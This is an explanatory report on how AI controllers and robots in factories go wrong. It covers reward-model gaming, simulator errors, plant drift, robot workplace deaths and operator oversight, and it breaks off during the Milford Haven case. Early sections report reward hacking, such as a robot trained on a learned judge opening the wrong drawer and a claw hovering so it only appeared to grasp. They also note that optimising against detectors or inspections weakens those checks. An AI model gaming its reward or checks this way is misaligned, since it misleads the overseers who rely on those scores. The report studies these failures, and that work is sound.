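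### A proxy that rewards the wrong result

Factories increasingly use cameras and neural networks to score the quality of work, and developers have begun to train robots on such scores. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a robot that had to open the middle drawer of several. The robot trained on scores from a reward model, a neural network that rates the robot's work from camera images.

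In simulation, training raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2% to 27.4%. But the share of runs in which it failed and opened the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points. When the researchers trained the same robot on the simulator's record of which drawer had opened, its success rate rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training. Wrong-drawer failures were 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on the reward model and 10.0% after training on the true record. The failure rate was fairly clearly higher after training on the reward model than after training on the true record, but the size of the difference is uncertain (14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25).

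Developers normally check that a reward model distinguishes success from failure and that success rises during training. This one passed both checks. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. In most of the failed test runs the robot achieved very little, and these runs made the model look accurate because they were easy to score low.

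The mathematics explains why both results grew together. Training of this kind pulls the robot towards higher scores while keeping it close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new frequency of each outcome is

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β lets training move the robot further from where it started. Suppose the robot begins with 17% right drawer, 14% wrong drawer and 69% neither. With invented scores of 0.6 for either drawer and 0.1 for neither, and β = 0.5, the shares become 30%, 25% and 45%. An outcome grows when it scores better than whatever it replaces, and a wrong drawer scores much better than no drawer.

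That gives developers a check they can run before training. In a second task, stacking coloured blocks, Luo and colleagues used it to predict which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. They fixed the problem by scoring each run on images redrawn as if the other objects had never moved, so the robot gained nothing by moving them.

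A factory manager would have had little reason to intervene, since the success rate was rising. The comparison with a factory has limits, because a robot that starts at 17% success would never be used on a production line. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot policies, reports that researchers have hardly studied how far a robot can optimise against a learned judge before the score stops reflecting how well it does the task. The limited evidence on how well reward models resist gaming comes from each model's own developers.

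Replacing the camera software with a person doesn't remove the problem. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched video clips of a robot claw and picked the ones where it seemed closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth.

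A proxy can also be too strict. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes a robot that kept dropping a nut and flipping it over while learning to fit it on a bolt. The researchers suspected that the reward required a particular side of the nut to face up, although both sides were the same. The robot completed the task after they removed that requirement and adjusted the scale of its movements. Because they changed both, the strict reward is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the failures.

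### A simulator that is wrong where it matters

A controller trained in a simulator can only be as good as the simulator. The clearest industrial numbers come from a learned controller, described by Lademann and colleagues, that ran the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. It controlled a boiler, a storage tank and two engines that produce both heat and electricity, updating its commands every three minutes. Its main job was to supply water at 70 °C during production.

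During 90 simulated days, the learned controller supplied energy for 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 cents for the ordinary rule-based controller. It also fell short of the required temperature by slightly less. In three-day trials on the real network, the learned controller cost more, at 8.6 cents compared with 8.3, and fell short of the required temperature by 3.5 °C, compared with 1.1 °C for the rule-based controller.

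The simulator's developers had calibrated it on data from the plant, and over two days its totals for gas and electricity came within 5% and 6% of the measured ones. But several of the calibrated values had ended up at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests errors in the model or the measurements. The controller's strategy was also odd, as it constantly switched the storage tank between charging and discharging and never used the second engine.

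This is good evidence that success in a simulator may not carry over. It is weaker evidence that the controller exploited a particular error, because nobody traced the shortfall to one. The test also lasted only three days, and the two controllers started from different tank temperatures.

An optimiser working inside an imperfect model tends to choose options that the model overrates. Suppose 100 oven settings are equally good, and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount, typically €0.05 a unit. The setting that looks best will look about €0.13 a unit better than it is, because picking the highest estimate also picks a large error in its favour. Searching more settings makes this overestimate larger; with only ten, it would be about €0.08.

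*Digital Twin Calibration with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this problem in digital twins. While the optimiser works only inside the twin, no real measurements correct it, and a policy that seeks out the states where the twin is least certain will amplify the twin's inaccuracies. The method therefore subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward, which makes the policy more cautious in those states.

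Making a simulator more accurate doesn't always improve the control policies it produces. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Joyjeet Singh (2026) studied neural networks that predict how a four-legged robot will move, which are usually tested on how well they predict recorded motion. Singh took one simulator that produced walking policies and made 18 copies, each with a little extra training on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better over short periods, but 13 of them produced policies that could not make the robot walk properly in a separate physics model.

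Singh doesn't know why, but offers some clues. In an earlier set of tests, failed policies strayed between 6.6 and 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as a working policy did, into states where nobody had checked the simulator. The recording also contained no falls, and simulators trained on it almost never predicted one. Singh studied only one robot and one gait, and used no real hardware. Still, a factory that accepts a digital twin because it matches last year's data relies on the kind of test that failed here.

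A better test may be to run a trusted controller in the simulator and compare the results with reality. This test ranked the 19 simulators (including the original) much better than prediction error did, but Singh acknowledges that it may only have measured how far each copy had moved from the original. A factory replacing an existing controller could use that controller for the test.

*SPARR* (2026) reports that assembly-robot policies trained in simulation typically succeed up to about 80% of the time on real equipment, although the policies it worked with were nearly perfect in simulation. Position errors in the simulator may be part of the reason. When *FactoryBench* (2026) replayed 1,155 recorded pick-and-place runs in a simulator, the tool was about 13 mm from its real position, which is far too inaccurate for plugging in a connector. Some policies also learn tricks that work only in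 simulation. *A Balanced Data Diet* found that policies relying on quirks of simulated contact transferred worse than those that took a clean grip and inserted the part directly.

### A plant that has changed since training

A simulator can be right when engineers build it and wrong a year later. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, distinguishes this from ordinary model error. An accelerator drifts as temperatures change, parts settle and radiation damages it, while the simulator stays the same. Factories also change, for example when burners wear or a plant switches suppliers.

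Sometimes the change is so small that nobody would think to report it. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) describes a robot that learned assembly work from camera images. It failed when someone removed a red plastic block that had been in the background during training, and also when the path of a cable along its arm changed. The robot worked reliably after the researchers cropped the images to the work area and used pulleys to keep the cable in place, but they note that the underlying weakness remained. A cleaner tidying the bench could have stopped this robot, and a review of its objective would not have revealed that risk.

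*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) measured how well several robot policies performed when conditions such as lighting, camera angle and background changed. One policy's success rate fell from 79.0% to 58.3% and another's from 76.8% to 60.5%. Drops this large would be obvious on a production line, but a rise in a bonding oven's failure rate from zero to 3% would be harder to notice.

A change in a sensor can do more harm than a change in the process, because the controller acts on the sensor's readings. In injection moulding, a machine presses molten plastic into a mould, and a high pressure peak can mean that excess plastic is spoiling the part. *Learning Actionable World Models for Industrial Process Control* (2025) describes a setting in which a model may indicate that the pressure should be lowered when the sensor needs cleaning instead, and it therefore rules out fully automatic control there. A controller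 that could only adjust the pressure would respond to the false reading by lowering it, and would start spoiling parts that had been coming out well.

Training on the plant's own records avoids a simulator's errors, but *HOFLON* (2025) explains that it is difficult to estimate the value of actions the records don't contain. If operators have kept the bonding oven between 178 and 182 °C for ten years, their thousands of hours of data include nothing about running it at 172 °C.

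The AI at the Yokkaichi distillation column handled both winter and summer conditions, according to its owners. But Yokogawa itself defines such AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations only "to a certain extent". Lademann and colleagues expect that engineers may have to adapt the simulator and retrain the controller because of wear, new components or changes in energy prices. A factory should therefore budget for supervising and retraining the AI for as long as the AI is in use.

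### The same spread without AI

Production lines spread mistakes across thousands of units long before they used AI. In January 2019, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC discovered that it had been using a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that helps print circuits on silicon wafers. The supplier had treated one ingredient abnormally, which created a foreign polymer in the liquid, according to TSMC (2019). The company noticed the problem only when the share of working chips on finished wafers departed from normal.

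TSMC scrapped more wafers than it had first planned and expected the incident to cut that quarter's revenue by about US$550 million. It expected to make up the wafers in the next quarter, and it reported an actual loss of NT$3.4 billion, or roughly US$110 million at the time, in its annual report. News reports often give the US$550 million figure as the loss. AnandTech's *TSMC’s Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* mentions press reports of 10,000 to 30,000 affected wafers, which TSMC never confirmed.

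TSMC's remedies resemble those for the bonding line. The company strengthened its inspection of wafers during production and tightened its control of incoming material, both of which catch a fault closer to where it begins. Waiting for the final yield reveals the fault late, as waiting for the glue laboratory does, and each unit is worth far more than on the bonding line.

Boeing's 787 shows how long a fault can last when nobody measures it. Large sections of the aircraft are made of a carbon composite that is very stiff once cured, so workers fill small gaps between parts with thin pieces called shims. According to Boeing (2022), the surface along the fuselage joints may vary by no more than 0.005 inches (0.13 mm) over a 5-inch span. Aviation Week's *New 787 Problems Spotlight Boeing’s Quality Issues* reported that some shims were the wrong size and that hundreds of aircraft might be affected.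 American Machinist's *FAA Investigating Boeing 787 Structural Defects* reported that workers at a separate plant had clamped parts of the tail together too hard, which could leave gaps that were too wide.

Employees raised the issues, and Boeing stopped deliveries from October 2020 to August 2022. It then added checks of the joints to production. In August 2026 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, ordered repeated inspections of a joint near the wing on certain 787s that had already been built. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026), the gaps there may have been too large, and the force needed to pull the parts together may cause cracks at the fastener holes. Undetected cracks could eventually weaken the wing.

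The order covers 17 aircraft registered in the United States and 77 worldwide, according to AIAA's *FAA Mandates 787 Inspections After Wing Shim Issue Raises Fatigue Concerns* (2026). Each round of inspections can take up to 286 hours of work per aircraft. Boeing has said its analysis of composite gaps found no safety issue in the fleet already flying, and the FAA's order concerns cracks that may form, not an accident. But an aircraft with a badly filled gap can fly normally for years, so ordinary use gives almost no warning.

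Neither company says AI contributed to the fault. The cases are evidence of how mistakes spread and how late people notice them, but not of how often an AI would make such mistakes. An AI optimiser changes settings more often and keeps pushing for savings wherever no measurement shows a problem.

### What engineers already do about it

Factories have dealt with bad settings for a century by limiting what a controller may do, checking samples for drift and introducing changes gradually. These methods would stop many of the failures above, and it would be foolish to install an AI without them.

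Limits work well for dangers that somebody has foreseen and can measure. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) adds a separate layer of force limits to a robot that is learning assembly by trial and error. The limit is higher while the robot moves freely and drops as soon as it touches something. This protects the parts and the robot from hard impacts, whatever the robot has learned, but it doesn't prevent the robot from inserting the wrong part.

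A limit can also be too far from the target to protect quality. At Darmstadt, the ordinary controller takes over if the middle of the buffer tank leaves the range from 45 to 85 °C during production. The target for the top of the tank is 70 °C, so the water can be several degrees too cold without the controller taking over. An AI rewarded for saving energy will also tend to settle exactly on its limit, so if the bonding AI may go down to 178 °C and the thermometer reads 3 degrees high, the glue cures at 175 °C.

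Statistical process control is the standard way to watch for drift. Staff measure small samples, plot the averages on a chart and investigate any average outside the range where normal variation would almost always keep it. On the bonding line, they would measure the force each joint withstood, which is more informative than whether it passed. If the average strength fell by one standard deviation, the average of a five-joint sample would have about a 22% chance of crossing the usual limit. Detection would take about 40 hours on average instead of 61.

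A control chart can't detect problems in a quantity nobody measures. The factory could also plot oven temperature, and a chart centred on 180 °C would trigger an alarm as soon as the temperature left the allowed range. But an AI with permission to choose the temperature would trigger that alarm constantly, so engineers would probably widen the range or move its centre, which would remove the only warning that worked.

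An optimiser can also weaken the statistics behind a check. *No Free Checker* notes that one method for detecting robot failures keeps its statistical guarantee only while the robot's policy stays fixed. The guarantee weakens if developers train the policy against the detector. The same could happen on a line whose AI earns reward for passing inspection, because the inspectors' past error rate was measured on products that nobody had optimised to pass.

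Introducing a controller gradually is probably the best protection against a bad simulator. Three days on a research factory were enough to show that the Darmstadt controller did worse than the rules it was supposed to beat. A test on a digital twin, such as Siemens runs on production plans at Erlangen, is cheaper and catches plans that can't work, but it misses any mistake that is also in the twin.

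In a one-week trial, the laboratory would take 21 samples from the bonding line and have a 96% chance of finding a weak joint. But if the joints leave the oven strong and weaken only after a damp summer, the trial would look like a success, and the line would have made 201,600 housings during that week. The factory could artificially age some joints in a hot, humid chamber before approving the new setting. It could also record the oven temperature against each serial number, so that it knows which housings to recall if customers start returning broken ones.

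## What do deaths and injuries around factory robots show?

Mistakes on a production line can injure workers as well as spoil products. Factories have used industrial robots since the 1960s, and decades of accidents show how people get hurt around machines that move on their own. Most of these robots apparently followed fixed programs, so the accidents are good evidence about people working near automatic machines but only indirect evidence about AI.

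### How many people robots hurt

Robot-related accidents at work killed 41 people in the United States between 1992 and 2017, according to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne works at NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety. The national census of fatal injuries has no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its short accident descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and read every match. This method misses deaths whose descriptions use none of those words, and Layne believes the count is probably too low.

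NIOSH had earlier counted 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). That is 20 more deaths in a period two years shorter, so the two counts must be based on different search methods or different definitions of a robot death. Both counts average about two deaths a year.

Injuries are much more common than deaths. The US workplace regulator, OSHA, requires employers to report accidents that put a worker in hospital or cause an amputation. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues (2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022. They recommend guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or finger.

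The largest collection of cases is in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026). Three reviewers read 2,399 possible claims and confirmed 1,076 as robot-related. About 85% of those involved no more than a week off work, and one was for a death. A fifth were for strains and similar injuries, for example from lifting parts into a machine, so a "robot-related" injury doesn't always mean that a robot hit someone.

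South Korea reports more deaths than the United States. Industrial robots there killed 29 people and injured 326 from 2011 to 2020, according to Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. Machines caught or pinched the victim in 53% of cases and struck them in 34%. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* gives a similar total of 369 accidents for 2009 to 2019. Deaths make up 8% of the Korean casualties but only 0.1% of the Ohio claims. This gap probably overstates how much deadlier Korean robots are, because the Ohio figures include many minor injuries that other systems may never record.

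None of these counts is given as a rate, such as injuries per thousand hours spent near a robot. Layne found seven to nine US deaths in each period of five or six years, while the number of robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has therefore probably fallen, but nobody knows how many hours people spent within reach of one.

The counts also don't show whether a robot used AI, and even simpler facts are often missing. In 55% of claims, Suresh and colleagues could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they could not tell whether its power was on. Details like these have to come from individual cases.

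### Four accidents

Robert Williams, a Ford employee in Michigan, died in January 1979 in an automated storage area where machines fetched parts. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he had gone up to the third level to investigate a malfunction when a transfer vehicle struck him from behind. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* says instead that he was fetching a part by hand because the robot was too slow. In both accounts, he went in because a machine was performing poorly.

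Neither account mentions a sensor that could have detected him, and his family said the machine didn't even have a warning noise. Layne adds that the robot kept working and that nobody found him for 30 minutes.

A jury found the manufacturer, Litton, negligent and awarded $10 million, though Litton later settled for less without admitting fault. Litton argued that Ford had promised to train its staff and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout system was on. The state's supreme court never decided whether Ford had broken that promise. *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989) held that Litton could not recover the money from Ford either way.

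The death of Wanda Holbrook is much better documented. She was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, also in Michigan, on a line where robots welded trailer hitches. *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (Jarbou, 2021), a federal judge's opinion, describes the most likely course of events, which both sides agreed on.

The line had six zones separated by walls that moved up and down. On 7 July 2015, a robot in zone 150 reached over a lowered wall into zone 140 to collect a welded hitch. The hitch was crooked, so the robot could not pull it free and stopped with its arm across the wall. Holbrook entered zone 150 through its door, which shut down only that zone. To steer the stuck robot with its control panel, she also had to get into zone 140. She climbed over the wall, although the procedure was to leave zone 150, press a button at zone 140's own door, wait for a green light and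 put a lock on the open door.

Zone 140 was still running. Robots in the neighbouring zone 130 were programmed to bring a new hitch whenever sensors registered an empty fixture, and a shift of only 4 mm could make a hitch register as missing. This apparently happened after Holbrook moved the stuck robot. A robot from zone 130 brought the next hitch and crushed her head.

Opening the door to zone 150 should also have raised the protective wall between her and zone 140, but the wall couldn't rise because the fault she had come to fix had left a robot lying across it.

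Nobody knows why Holbrook skipped the procedure. Within hours of her death, the line had a new program that shut down all three zones when anyone opened one door. She had used the door to zone 150, so this program would probably have saved her even though she climbed the wall. Jarbou ruled that climbing the wall was misuse, but that Prodomax, which built the line, had foreseen it because the company had put the walls there partly to stop people from crossing. The ruling allowed the family's product-liability claims to continue but did not decide whether the line was defective.

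Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death* reported the family's original claim that a "malfunctioning robot" killed her. Based on the facts in the court's opinion, the robot followed its program, but the sensor signal was wrong.

In November 2023, a robot killed a man at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs robots and was checking the machine's sensor before a test run that sensor problems had already delayed by two days, according to The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death*. The robot, whose task was to lift boxes onto pallets, gripped him and pressed him against a conveyor belt.

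Security footage showed the man approaching the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered it. A police official quoted in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) rejected the claim that the robot had mistaken the man for a box. Many headlines made that claim, and Asia Business Daily attributed it to the police. The head of the investigation said that the machine was not an AI robot. In Kim's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, an Associated Press report, police said early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine. That may be true, but the error would be carrying a box near a machine that grabs boxes, during a job that required the machine to be on.

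The fourth accident happened in the same county on 21 September 2026, at a factory of the food company Ottogi SF. Workers were testing how a robot stacked export goods on pallets when it developed a fault. Two of them went in to check it. According to the company's account in NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026), one came out, assumed the other had left too, and pressed the reset button. Seol (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, reported that the other man was still inside, tidying products on the pallet. The robot crushed his upper body, and he died four days later.

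The labour ministry found that nobody had locked the machine off or tagged it, according to the regional broadcaster KNN's *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (2026). It also found that the victim, who worked for a contractor, normally drove a forklift and had no role in maintaining robots. At the end of September, investigators were still trying to find out why he was there and whether anyone was supervising. None of the reports mentions a sensor that could have detected him.

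### Most victims were dealing with a problem

All four victims had gone in because something was wrong or needed checking, and the US figures suggest that this is common. Maintenance was mentioned in the descriptions of 24 of the 41 deaths that Layne studied. Seventeen of those descriptions gave the type of work, and in 12 of the 17 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These are minimum figures, since many descriptions were too short to show what the victim was doing.

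The share of deaths that involved maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. Layne points out that the later descriptions were also more detailed, so the rise may not mean that maintenance became more dangerous.

In 32 of the 41 deaths, a robot moving under its own power hit the victim, but the figures can't show how often the robot was following its program and how often it was malfunctioning. Among the four cases, the machines in 2015 and 2026 followed their programs, and the one in 2023 probably did. Only the 1979 machine may have malfunctioned at the moment it killed someone. These four cases are not a representative sample, because they are ones that reached the courts or the news.

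Other short accounts fit the same pattern. In 2018, a US worker adjusted a sensor, asked an operator to restart the robots and watched them complete two cycles. The worker stepped in during the third, and a robot came down on the worker's head, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in an online register of accidents. In 2024, a palletiser's sweeper arm pinned a machine operator against a column at a cheese manufacturer, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Crushed By Palletizer Machine*. The operator may have entered the palletiser to straighten a crooked box.

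So a well-functioning robot can be very dangerous to someone standing in a space that its program treats as empty. At Ottogi SF, the robot killed a man after a restart, without malfunctioning. Better control software would still have treated the space as empty.

### Lockout, and why people skip it

Lockout means cutting a machine's power and locking the switch in the off position before anyone enters. Each person puts their own padlock on the switch, adds a tag with their name, and keeps the key. They release any stored energy, such as compressed air or the weight of a raised arm, and then try to start the machine to check that it stays off. It cannot restart until the last person has come out and removed their padlock.

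Lockout works because it doesn't depend on what anyone believes. At Ottogi SF, it would have put two padlocks on the switch, and pressing reset would have done nothing, even if the colleague outside had still been sure the area was empty.

Lockout takes time, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a palletiser jams 12 times in an eight-hour shift. Clearing each jam takes 30 seconds, and locking out and restarting takes another 6 minutes. Following the procedure every time takes 78 minutes, or 16% of the shift, while reaching in without locking out takes 6 minutes in total. A supervisor who is behind on the day's orders can pressure workers to skip lockout just by asking why the line keeps stopping.

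The shortcut also seems safe to the people who take it. If it causes a serious injury once in 100,000 jams, a worker who takes it for 12 jams a shift, 220 shifts a year, would work an average of 38 years before being seriously hurt by it. A company with 40 such workers would have about one serious injury a year.

There is little evidence that production pressure caused the four deaths. Nobody knows Holbrook's reasons, and there is no mention of pressure in the published findings on the two Korean deaths, although the 2023 test was running late. But the design of Holbrook's line favoured production, because shutting down one zone let the others keep working. Shutting down several zones at every entry is safer for anyone who uses the door, but it also stops more production each time, which gives people another reason to avoid the door.

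Besides pressure, another obstacle to locking out robots is that some jobs need the power on. Holbrook had to move the stuck robot, and the worker in 2018 wanted to see whether the adjusted sensor worked. Workers can't observe a robot's fault while it is locked out. According to OSHA's archived guidance on robotics, many accidents happen during programming, testing, setup and adjustment, when workers may be temporarily within the robot's reach. Robot standards allow some of this work under other safeguards, but those depend more on sensors and people's behaviour than a padlock does.

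### What changes when AI directs the robot

People near a robot rely on guessing its next move. The worker who watched two cycles in 2018 presumably expected to know the third. Such guesses can fail even when the program is simple, as when Holbrook could not see that a sensor had registered an empty fixture. They would fail more often with an AI that chooses its path from camera images or changes the order of jobs when a delivery is late. Operators at the Yokkaichi chemical plant had time to phone a colleague when the AI's valve settings surprised them, but a person beside a moving arm does not have that time.

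An AI could also improve safety by detecting people. A camera system that stopped the robot whenever a person was within reach might have prevented all four deaths. But it would have to recognise people in unusual positions, such as bent over a pallet or half hidden behind a fixture, and its training images might include few of these because maintenance is rare compared with normal production. If the system worked for years without a mistake, workers would also have good reason to treat it as a substitute for lockout.

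Restarting the line needs particular care. At Ottogi SF, a person wrongly concluded that the robot's work area was empty, and software relying on a door sensor could make the same mistake. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a worker in 2019 who went into a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door from the inside. The control system receives the same signal from a closed door whether or not the area is empty. An AI optimizing for output per hour would also favor restarting as soon as its information allowed, because time spent on lockout reduces output.

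A padlock on a switch that physically cuts a robot's power prevents software from starting the robot as reliably as it prevents a colleague from doing so. A button that only signals the control system to keep the robot still is weaker protection, because it relies on the same software that might be wrong.

A highly automated line would put fewer people at risk, but those who went in would mostly be doing the work that was dangerous in the cases above. Some would not know the machine well. The forklift driver at Ottogi SF is an extreme example, but Suresh and colleagues found 98 Ohio claims from temporary workers in manufacturing, and note that such workers often lack safety training and familiarity with the workplace. A lights-out factory might also have nobody nearby to notice an accident, and even in a plant full of people it took 30 minutes to find Williams.

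### Do robots still reduce total harm?

Removing people from dangerous work can prevent more injuries than robots cause. Robots take over heavy lifting, welding and repetitive movements that wear out workers' backs and joints. Counts of robot injuries leave out the injuries that robots prevent. According to Dinerstein's *Robots, and Our Physical and Mental Health*, a German study found that exposure to robots reduced workers' risk of reporting a disability by 5% and their exposure to very physically demanding tasks by 4%. The study found no significant effect on mental strain.

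The Ohio figures are consistent with this. Robot-related claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and those from manufacturing fell from 68 to 23 a year. Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards and better robots helped. That is plausible, but the figures are not adjusted for the number of workers or robots, and 2020 was a pandemic year. Suresh and colleagues also cite research showing that injury rates in developing countries rose in the first years after factories adopted robots and fell later.

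Robots probably reduce total harm, but the remaining jobs can still become more dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten operators each spend 2,000 hours a year beside a line. The company automates it, and two technicians now each spend 200 hours a year inside, at 20 times the risk per hour. Their 400 hours carry as much risk as 8,000 of the operators' hours, compared with 20,000 before, so the expected number of injuries falls by 60%. But each technician faces twice the yearly risk that an operator did.

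The factory's injury total would show only the improvement. To see the risk to the technicians, the company would have to record how many hours people spend inside the guarded areas and what they do there.

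## Can operators notice a fault in time to act?

Most people who oversee an automated plant work at screens, away from its robots. They have to notice that something has gone wrong, find out what it is, and correct it before it ruins the product or hurts anyone. Crews at two oil refineries, Milford Haven in Wales in 1994 and Texas City in the United States in 2005, had hours to do this and failed. Neither accident involved a learned controller, but the same difficulties arise in plants that have one. A psychologist had described most of these difficulties by 1983.

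### The hardest moments and the least practice

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder. Designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator gets the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

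Operators need practice to take over a process, and automation gives them less of it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. These skills fade without use, so someone who has watched a screen for years may have become a beginner again. If the process starts to swing after a takeover, that person will struggle to tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing it. Operators also usually take over when the process is already behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than running it normally.

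An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

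Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

Automatic control can also hide a fault. Suppose a steam heater slowly clogs with scale. The controller opens the steam valve from 50% to 60%, and later to 80%, which keeps the temperature at its setpoint for weeks. The temperature starts to fall only once the valve is fully open and the controller can't compensate any further. A chart of the valve position would have shown the trend much earlier. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual movements of this kind.

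*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument with no new experiment, and it doesn't claim that every operator becomes passive. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

### What experiments have found

Vigilance experiments generally find that people gradually miss more as time passes, so Bainbridge's claim that they cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour is a little too strong. Even so, a plant has a weak safeguard if it depends on a night-shift operator noticing a rare change that sets off no alarm.

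People also accept bad advice from machines. In a 1992 simulator experiment, 75% of pilots using an automated checklist followed its wrong instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. Only 25% made that mistake with a traditional checklist. Ethical Psychology (2026), a blog on ethics in health care, summarises an older review of 74 studies, which found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms. Clinicians who made 20 wrong decisions in a hundred cases without advice would therefore make about 25 with wrong advice.

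More automation could make such failures worse, because it leaves people with less to do. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The meta-analysis compared systems that left more to the person, for example by only pointing out information, with systems that did more, such as choosing or carrying out an action. They called the expected result the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

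The meta-analysis measured this with rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. The correlation between the amount of automation and performance was +0.51 when the automation worked, but −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Both effects seemed stronger when the extra automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. In that case, the correlation with manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but that figure appears to rest on only two experiments. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students.

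Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, ran a larger test in which 204 students did a simulated air traffic control task, keeping aircraft from coming too close to each other. Half of the students had software that highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and half had software that changed an aircraft's height by itself. Each kind missed six of the 30 conflicts.

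The students whose software acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to resolve the conflicts it missed, a moderate effect of a little under half a standard deviation. They resolved about as many of these conflicts and made fewer false alarms. A twelve-second delay would rarely matter for an oven but would matter a great deal for a robot arm moving towards someone. The delay may also be longer in real plants, where automation that failed one time in five, as it did in the experiment, would not stay in use for long and operators would be much less prepared for a failure.

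Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes how they felt. When a student's workload rose one point above that student's own average on a ten-point scale, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. More fatigue also made students worse at resolving missed conflicts. But when a student's trust in the software rose, the odds improved by a factor of 1.36. In an earlier experiment by the same group, rising trust had slowed people down. Training operators simply to distrust the AI would therefore be a mistake.

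Professional crews may cope better than students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of their control room. With more automation, they handled failures no worse and were more aware of the situation.

Wickens and colleagues dispute that this was a fair test. The system under study, which helped crews follow procedures, never failed. The fault was a broken valve in the simulated plant, so it is not surprising that a working assistant helped. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. The measure of awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. The operators' own ratings also suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop. These are good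 objections, but they don't show that professionals suffer as much as students, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex plants.

AI can help operators when its advice is good. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had 47 people deal with upsets in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with AI recommendations and some without. The recommendations reduced the workload people reported and improved their awareness. The paper also describes an earlier nuclear experiment with 32 graduate students, in which a support system cut both errors and decision time by 25%. These results are a good reason to install advisory systems, but they don't show how operators will respond when the advice is wrong.

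These experiments also provide little evidence about the gradual loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. The students in the air traffic experiment learned and performed the task on the same day, so their slower responses must have come from attention, not from years without practice. A test of lost skill would have to follow operators for years after a plant automated their work.

### Milford Haven: too many alarms

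On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, and staff shut down every unit except one. A few hours before an explosion there, an alarm for low liquid level in that unit caused several valves to close, according to *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a Belgian government note by Direction risques chimiques. When the level recovered, one valve stayed shut, but the control room's screens showed it as open.

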